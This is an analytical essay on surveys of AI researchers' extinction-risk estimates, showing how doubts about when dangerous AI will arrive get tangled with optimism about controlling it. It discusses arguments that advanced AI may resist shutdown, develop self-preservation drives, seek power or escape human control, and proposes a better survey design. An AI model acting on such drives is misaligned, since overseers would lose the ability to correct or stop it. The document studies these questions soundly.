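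Neither date measures when dangerous AI will arrive. A researcher who expects a world war to set science back by decades is supposed to leave that out when answering the HLMI question, but not when answering the extinction question. A machine can also be feasible without endangering anyone, if laboratories could build it but never do.

### Filling in years or filling in probabilities

Even with the definition fixed, the estimated date depends on whether people are asked for years or for probabilities. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and wrote how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given numbers of years and wrote the probability that the milestone would be feasible by then. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away.

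Grace and colleagues saw the same tendency in earlier rounds, and they don't know which format is more accurate. They weight the two equally, so 2047 falls between the dates the two groups would have given separately, roughly 2040 and 2057.

Over a century this hardly affects the division, because both groups expect HLMI well before 2123, but over shorter periods it matters a lot. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe within 20 years at 5%, and HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, it has a 56% chance of arriving within 20, and dividing 5% by 56% gives 9%. If it takes 34 years to reach a 50% chance, the chance within 20 years is 33%, and the same division gives 15%.

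The problem with the longer period is that nobody was asked about it. Respondents who were given fixed years estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and any later probability comes from a curve the team fitted to those three answers. Two researchers could give the same three answers even if one expects HLMI soon after year 40 and the other thinks that if it hasn't come by then, it never will. Both would get the same curve, so it can't identify someone like Dora, who doubts that dangerous AI will ever arrive.

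### Dividing one average by another

Most people who try dividing risk by the chance of arrival will use published averages, which introduces another error. For example, if Ana and Ben give an average risk of 5% for the next 100 years and an average chance of arrival of 55%, dividing one by the other gives 9%. But Ana's own ratio is 50% and Ben's is 5%, so the average of their ratios is 27.5%.

In general, if a is each person's chance of arrival and r is the risk they see once dangerous AI has arrived:

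mean(a × r) / mean(a) = mean(r) + covariance(a, r) / mean(a)

The covariance is negative when the people who most doubt that dangerous AI will arrive would also fear it most if it did, and the result is then too low. Dividing the averages weights each person by the probability they give to arrival, so Ben counts ten times as much as Ana. Capability skeptics therefore count least, although the division was meant to reveal their views.

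Doing the division separately for each respondent avoids this, but it can give impossible results when the chance of arrival is very small. If someone writes 2% for the risk because it feels suitably small, and their fitted curve gives HLMI a 1% chance of arriving by 2123, the division gives a 200% chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives. The ratio is least reliable for the strongest capability skeptics. It could still roughly separate people who doubt arrival from those who don't.

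### What happened when the dates moved

Another approach is to check whether risk estimates change when timelines do. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the even-odds date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. But the mean answers to the general and control questions about extinction each changed by about a percentage point or less, and neither median changed.

Neither of those questions had a time limit, so the answers don't show that timing has little to do with how researchers estimate risk. If someone was already sure that dangerous AI would arrive eventually, learning that it will come in 2047 rather than 2060 gives them no reason to change an undated estimate, unless they think the 13 extra years would have made it safer.

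Suppose Emma is sure that dangerous AI will arrive eventually, with the same chance each year until it does, and thinks it has a 15% chance of quickly causing a catastrophe whenever it comes. If her even-odds date moves from 2060 to 2047, her answers in 2023 change like this:

| Period in the question | Even odds by 2060 | Even odds by 2047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next 10 years | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Next 100 years | 12.7% | 14.2% |
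| No time limit | 15% | 15% |

Her ten-year answer rises by almost half, her 100-year answer rises by about an eighth, and her undated answer doesn't change. The researcher survey had no ten-year question, and its 100-year question was new in 2023, so there were no earlier answers to compare. A comparison would have been useful because the FAOL date had just moved from 2164, well outside the next 100 years, to 2116, just inside them. Anyone who thinks only FAOL-level machines could be dangerous should have raised their 100-year answer noticeably.

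The 2022 sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in the general question's mean runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. People's beliefs about control may also have changed. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicized open letters about AI safety appeared between the two surveys. Some researchers may have come to expect advanced AI sooner and also become more confident that it can be controlled, which would leave their risk estimates unchanged.

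In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the mean answer to the general risk question rose to 18.3% and the median rose from 5% to 10%. The median exaggerates the change, because a small shift in the 2023 answers would already have moved it to 10%. The mean across all three versions of the question is a better guide, and it rose from about 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2% among 1,489 people in 2024. If the answers were as spread out as before, that rise is about two standard errors, so it's probably real but small. The forecast date for HLMI became five years earlier over the same period, but these figures don't show whether that caused the increase.

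### Forecasts for the next few years

The best short-range evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. They answer new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence.

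In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Members gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

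| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The speed of progress matters most for the nearest date, as it does for Emma. The institute summarizes the result as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030.

These answers are good evidence that experts' risk estimates depend on how soon powerful AI arrives, at least when a question makes them think about it. Capability skepticism can lower a risk estimate. For example, a researcher who confidently expects slow progress has a reason to answer 2% for this century, but might answer 10% if they changed their mind about the pace.

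The question doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. The rapid scenario therefore raises both the chance that dangerous AI arrives and the chance that people mishandle it. The question also excludes takeovers that most people survive, so its results aren't comparable with the researcher survey's 18%. Even with rapid progress, the median expert gives a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens this century. Doubts about whether AI will become capable can't explain much of that confidence, because the scenario already assumes AI at least as good as the best humans.

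The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe that size from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of that risk for each expert before taking the median, which avoids the mistake of dividing one average by another. The median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

Combining the two scenarios into one overall estimate requires knowing how likely the experts think each one is. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the rapid scenario is the closest match, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. An expert could give this answer because they are certain that 23% of the panel will say so, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first presented the figure as a plain probability and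 corrected the wording after criticism.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 for AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. That date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives this an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, and the date with even odds is closer to 2057. Anyone dividing a risk estimate by the chance of AGI by 2050 would get a result a fifth too low if they used 50% instead of 40%.

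Short-range questions about smaller disasters are less helpful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual, which could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying those gives about a 16% chance of any such AI disaster by 2031, yet the first group gave more than 10% to each of 18 kinds. The kinds overlap and the two groups of experts differ, but much of the mismatch probably comes from asking about many risks one at a time.

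Some researchers at AI companies give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. He must think that, under those conditions, AI capable of killing everyone has at least a 70% chance of arriving in that time. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without naming a period, so readers can infer almost nothing from his figure about when he expects such AI.

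### Checking forecasts against events

People can check short-range forecasts. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave much lower risk estimates than AI experts. Checking forecasts of AI progress tests only beliefs about capability, so it can't settle who is right about extinction. If the superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, they probably underestimated the chance that advanced AI would arrive, but they could still be right that people would keep control of it.

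LEAP's own forecasts already face the same kind of test. In April and May 2026, its members predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best model's result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

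The 2023 researcher survey's forecasts for mathematics were much too slow. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million award. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it, developed with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day.

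The survey's strict wording required the AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans," but Alpöge steered Claude toward a promising approach before it went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes LEAP's looser test, in which AI only had to solve such a problem or "substantially assist" in solving it. The Riemann proof clearly meets that test. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert had given AI a 60% chance of meeting it by 2040.

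Mathematicians were surprised too. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, 2026) that he had never expected to see even that result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking."

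One early milestone doesn't mean that HLMI is equally close, since HLMI also has to do physical jobs such as wiring a house. But the milestone should change the risk estimates of people like Ana much more than those of people like Ben. If researchers' short-range risk estimates jump in the next survey, that will be a sign that many of them had been reasoning like Ana.

### Capability skepticism in October 2026

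In early 2025, more than three-quarters of the 475 people surveyed for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence still doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough for AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

A more recent poll suggests views have become more mixed. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026, before the Riemann proof. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), in Romanian, reports that about 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and only 4% (four people) thought it impossible.

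With 103 respondents, the 22% has a margin of error of about 8 points, even if the sample was otherwise perfect. The poll's definition of AGI is also easier to meet than HLMI or LEAP's definition of AGI. It requires handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, but doesn't mention cost or physical work. Someone could say that this kind of AGI exists today and still expect HLMI to be decades away.

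In the same poll, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and about 66% said that AGI exists already or will within five years. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. A survey that used "needs a breakthrough" to identify people who think AGI is far off would misclassify them.

The poll's risk question also mixes beliefs about timing with beliefs about control and harm. Asked how plausible it was that an AI that can improve itself would become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% of respondents said very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not plausible at all. But 26% thought AI could already improve itself in this way, while 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. Someone who thinks AI can already do this but finds the danger implausible is probably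 confident that people can control such a system, or that it couldn't do much harm. Someone in the second group who finds the danger implausible may just think such an AI won't exist within five years.

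## Asking about timing and control in separate questions

Asking about timing and control separately is the most direct way to learn why someone's estimate is low. Severin Field (2025) did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people on the list had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship program in Cambridge. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. These are the results for seven of the statements:

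| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
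| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The 43% and the 77% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could think a forecast of 50% overstates it and still consider 5% enough to be concerned about.

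Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future AIs won't have their own goals, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The "controllable tool" group knew less about safety research and wanted AGI sooner.

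These clusters are mostly about control. Field's diagram of them shows the statements with the strongest correlations, and "too far away" isn't among them. The diagram does include "timelines," but these are about when respondents *want* AGI rather than when they expect it.

### Do the same people hold both beliefs?

A correlation of 0 means two answers show no tendency to rise or fall together, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Agreement that AGI is too far away had a correlation of 0.22 with the belief that AIs will be tools and 0.23 with the belief that we can always turn them off. It was somewhat more closely related to thinking that the risks are overstated (0.33) and to doubting that existing methods can produce AGI (−0.31 with the statement that they can).

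The correlations between the "too far away" statement and other beliefs are weak, although Field describes them as high. A correlation of 0.23 means that either answer accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in the other. Because the sample is small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.4.

A handful of safety researchers, who reject both statements, account for much of this link. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Differences between the average answers of safety researchers, academics and industry researchers account for over 40% of the 0.23 correlation. Within those groups, the correlation is only about 0.14. But a single answer on a five-point scale measures a person's beliefs crudely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are.

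If the correlation of 0.23 also holds between simply agreeing and not agreeing, the sample divides roughly like this:

| | Agrees that we can always turn AIs off | Doesn't agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees that AGI is too far away | 20% | 22% |
| Doesn't agree | 15% | 43% |

About 37% hold exactly one of the two beliefs, so many people seem to be like Ana, who doubts only that dangerous AI is coming, and many like Ben, who trusts only that people can control it. Another 20% hold both beliefs, compared with the roughly 15% we would expect if the beliefs were unrelated.

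But better wording can't sort the 20% into one type or the other. Suppose Farid thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in the next 100 years, a 10% chance that people lose control of it if it arrives, and a 50% chance that losing control ends in catastrophe. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe in that period is then 0.5%. If a survey tells him to assume that dangerous AI arrives, he answers 5%, which is still low. Separate questions would reveal all three beliefs, but they wouldn't single out one as the reason for his low estimate, because his doubts about arrival and about loss of control each make it ten times lower.

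His beliefs may also share a cause. Someone who sees AI as a fancy statistical method has reason to think both that AGI is far off and that AI will never resist a shutdown. News of an AI system pursuing its own goals might then change both beliefs at once, but it should change Ben's mind mainly about control.

### What the agreement scales leave out

Field's respondents gave no probabilities for these statements, so nobody can multiply their answers together or compare them with a 5% estimate of extinction. A respondent who agreed that we can always turn AIs off might have been 80% confident or 99.9% confident, and over a century that difference would matter a great deal.

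Some of the statements also combine two beliefs. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" is about both when AGI will arrive and what deserves worry. A researcher who expects AGI in five years should disagree, and so should one who expects it in 60 years but thinks preparing for it will take that long. The off-switch statement doesn't specify which AIs it covers, so a respondent could be right about today's chatbots and wrong about a superintelligence.

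Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern.

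In an experiment within the survey, each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. One text was by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and coauthor of a leading AI textbook, and another was an ordinary news story that didn't discuss extinction. Participants' answers barely changed, and the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. This result doesn't support the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments, though a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

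### Gates's interviews

Field drew the statements from objections that researchers raised in interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. In February and March 2022, Gates talked to 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before.

Gates raised the issues one at a time, first asking whether AI would ever become capable enough to replace all current human jobs, and if so when. Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The third question was about the argument that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, because a system that is off can't reach its goals.

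Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that such AI would arrive. About a third of those people mentioned a date within 50 years, and 40% mentioned one between 50 and 200 years away. Some gave more than one answer. Fifty-five of the 97 researchers said at some point that the first argument was valid, and 55 said the same of the second. Forty never accepted the first, and 36 never accepted the second.

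As in Field's survey, the two kinds of doubt went together to some extent. People who thought advanced AI would never arrive were more likely to reject both arguments. But most of those who rejected at least one argument still expected advanced AI, so their reasons can't all have been about timing. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers wouldn't give an AI objectives that led to this behavior, and that people or other AIs would be overseeing it, both of which express optimism about control.

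Even in conversation, the first argument combined the claim that AI won't do exactly what its designers want with the claim that this is dangerous. Some researchers objected that alignment doesn't need to be perfect, or that humans have alignment problems too. They could accept the first claim and reject only the second, but an answer of "invalid" on a questionnaire would not have shown this.

The interviews also show that these opinions can be unsettled. Thirty people said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, and nine of them also estimated when it might. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first argument in the same conversation. A survey that took one answer from each of them would have made their views look much firmer than they were.

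Gates says the response rate was very low and biased the sample toward friendly people. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories. The conversations took place before ChatGPT, so the percentages are now less useful than the objections, and the dates in particular may be badly outdated.

### The alignment problem in the 2023 researcher survey

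The 2023 researcher survey also asked about control without asking for a probability of disaster. It summarized Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," and then asked three questions about it. Grace and colleagues found that 41% of respondents considered this a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. 36% said it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% said it was much harder.

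So 54% thought the problem at least very important, and 57% thought it harder than most. It therefore seems unlikely that researchers' low estimates come mainly from thinking that control is easy. But a hard problem can still be solvable, and respondents were comparing this one with other problems in AI, many of which researchers have solved. Ben could call alignment the hardest problem in the field and still trust engineers to solve it in time.

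Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem today than on other problems. The word "today" makes this question about control depend on timing too. One would expect this answer from capability skeptics, who think there is plenty of time, but also from people who think that useful work has to wait until more advanced systems exist or that enough people are already working on the problem.

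Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that researchers have come to see the problem as more important, more urgent and harder since 2016. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If the 5% mainly reflected doubts about control, it should have risen. Perhaps something else offset the change, or perhaps the median stayed the same because people like round numbers.

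About 650 respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Most (82%) thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought it likely or very likely that some would often surprise humans. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. The power-seeking question bears on loss of control without mentioning extinction, but its fixed date mixes in beliefs about timing. A low answer could come from someone who expects AI in 2043 to be well-behaved, or from someone who expects it to be too weak to seek power.

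### Asking what worries researchers most

Some surveys don't separate beliefs about timing, control and harm at all. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, and only 3% named existential risk, such as a rogue AI taking over.

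This figure measures priority rather than probability. Ana, Ben and Carla all put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and all three might write "misinformation" because it is already happening. Someone else might put the risk of extinction at 1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad. So the 3% is compatible with the 2023 researcher survey, in which the median estimate was 5% or 10% and 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

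In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who categorized most of the answers, writes that they weren't valuable for their predictive power. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues also take the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, which doesn't follow from what people worry about most. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although respondents had to decide for themselves what AGI meant.

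The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team divided answers into categories. There were about 50 categories, so even the most common worry, malicious use, got only 11%. Alignment and control was a separate category with 4%, as was human disempowerment with 1%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most about 8%, since one answer could count in up to three categories.

Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't, so doubts that AGI will arrive seem to make this worry rarer. But about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named something else, and we can't tell from their answers whether they trust people to control it, expect it in 200 years, or just worry more about jobs.

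Katja Grace argues that her survey's methods were stronger than the UK survey's, citing a response rate of 15% compared with 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for the UK survey, but that counts everyone who started it. Their final data include 4,260 people, or 4.3% of the 99,516 they invited.

### Can such surveys produce meaningful probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach of the 2023 researcher survey. They think it treats researchers as having special access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The second complaint is only partly fair, since Grace and colleagues emphasize that the survey's answers varied enormously. But the numbers don't show why people disagree.

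Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully.

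Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do, or when it could do it.

Dietterich's objection to the assumption that HLMI is built is about how people report the answers. A journalist who drops the words "if HLMI is built" misreports the result. The question itself is fine, because without the assumption researchers can't learn what a capability skeptic thinks about control. It would be fairer, though, to let respondents who reject the assumption say so.

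Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because a low estimate is difficult to interpret without the missing details. But the complaint supports asking more specific questions rather than giving up on probabilities.

Grace has two replies to the general criticism. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to show that this is false. Second, policy always rests on guesses about the future. If a government decides to regulate a technology or rush it, someone has guessed how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable.

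The first reply is convincing, because it depends only on many researchers taking the risk seriously. The second justifies asking the question, but it doesn't show that 5% is closer to the truth than 0.5%. Neither helps much with finding the reasons behind an estimate. For that purpose, forecasts have to reflect what the respondent actually thinks, but they don't have to be accurate, since even a badly mistaken belief about arrival can be the reason for someone's answer.

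### A design that could tell the beliefs apart

A better survey would ask the same people about each step. It would first need to define the capability precisely. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AGI, which can do most cognitive work as well as humans, from artificial superintelligence, which can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. Asking when people expect each one would identify those who expect AGI soon but doubt superintelligence, as many skeptics in the adversarial collaboration did.

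The core questions could look like this:

| Question | Belief it measures |
| --- | --- |
| What is the chance that artificial superintelligence exists by 2050? By 2125? Ever? | Timing |
| Suppose it first exists in 2050. What is the chance that, within the next 20 years, humans are unable to direct, correct or stop it for at least a year? | Control |
| Suppose that this has happened. What is the chance that it leads to human extinction within 50 years? To permanent disempowerment without extinction? | Harm |

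The second question names a year because people may think that later AI will be safer. Giving some respondents 2035 and others 2080 would show how much the year affects their answers. The question also specifies a loss of control lasting at least a year, rather than forever. If the loss were permanent by definition, it would already amount to disempowerment, and someone like Carla, who expects humanity to regain its power, could not express her view.

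A separate question should cover catastrophes that happen while people still have control, such as a war fought with obedient AI. Respondents should also be able to give very small probabilities, such as "one in ten million," and to say that they consider a question's assumption impossible. Rejecting the assumption identifies a strong capability skeptic whom an ordinary survey might miss.

Each respondent would answer all of these questions in random order. A loss of control might seem remote to people who have just thought about a distant date, and likely to people who have just pictured extinction. Random order lets researchers measure such effects. They can also analyze only each person's first answer, which no earlier question could have influenced.

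Half of the respondents should estimate the overall chance of catastrophe before estimating the separate steps, and half afterward. If the probabilities of the steps multiply to much less than the direct estimates, the cause might be the bias Nate Soares warns about in long lists of steps, or it might be careless direct estimates. Asking respondents to explain the mismatch would help distinguish the two. Grace's team already tests its questions by having people talk aloud while they take the survey, and the same method could show whether respondents really accept the assumptions.

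### How many people would it take?

Comparing two versions of a question takes a surprisingly large sample, because researchers' estimates vary so much. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two means, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed for each version is:

n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

SD is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the general extinction question, detecting a 3-point difference takes roughly 900 people per version. Detecting a 1.8-point difference takes about 2,600, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d.

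The 2023 researcher survey found a difference of 1.8 points between the general question and the 100-year version. Testing that difference properly would take more than 5,000 people, almost twice as many as took the whole survey. With the 1,321 and 655 answers it had to the two questions, the survey would have missed a real effect of that size about three times in five.

Giving both versions to the same people requires a much smaller sample. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, about 770 people in total would be enough to detect a 1.8-point difference. But people who see both versions may adjust their answers to look consistent, which would hide the wording effect the team wants to measure.

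Separate questions about timing, control and harm largely avoid this problem because they don't depend on small differences between means. Of 1,000 respondents, perhaps 550 would put the overall risk below 10%. The team could then count how many of them doubt that superintelligence will arrive this century, and how many expect it but trust people to control it. Each share would have a margin of error of about 4 points. At the 2023 response rate of 15%, this would take about 6,700 invitations, a little over a third of the number that reached researchers that year.
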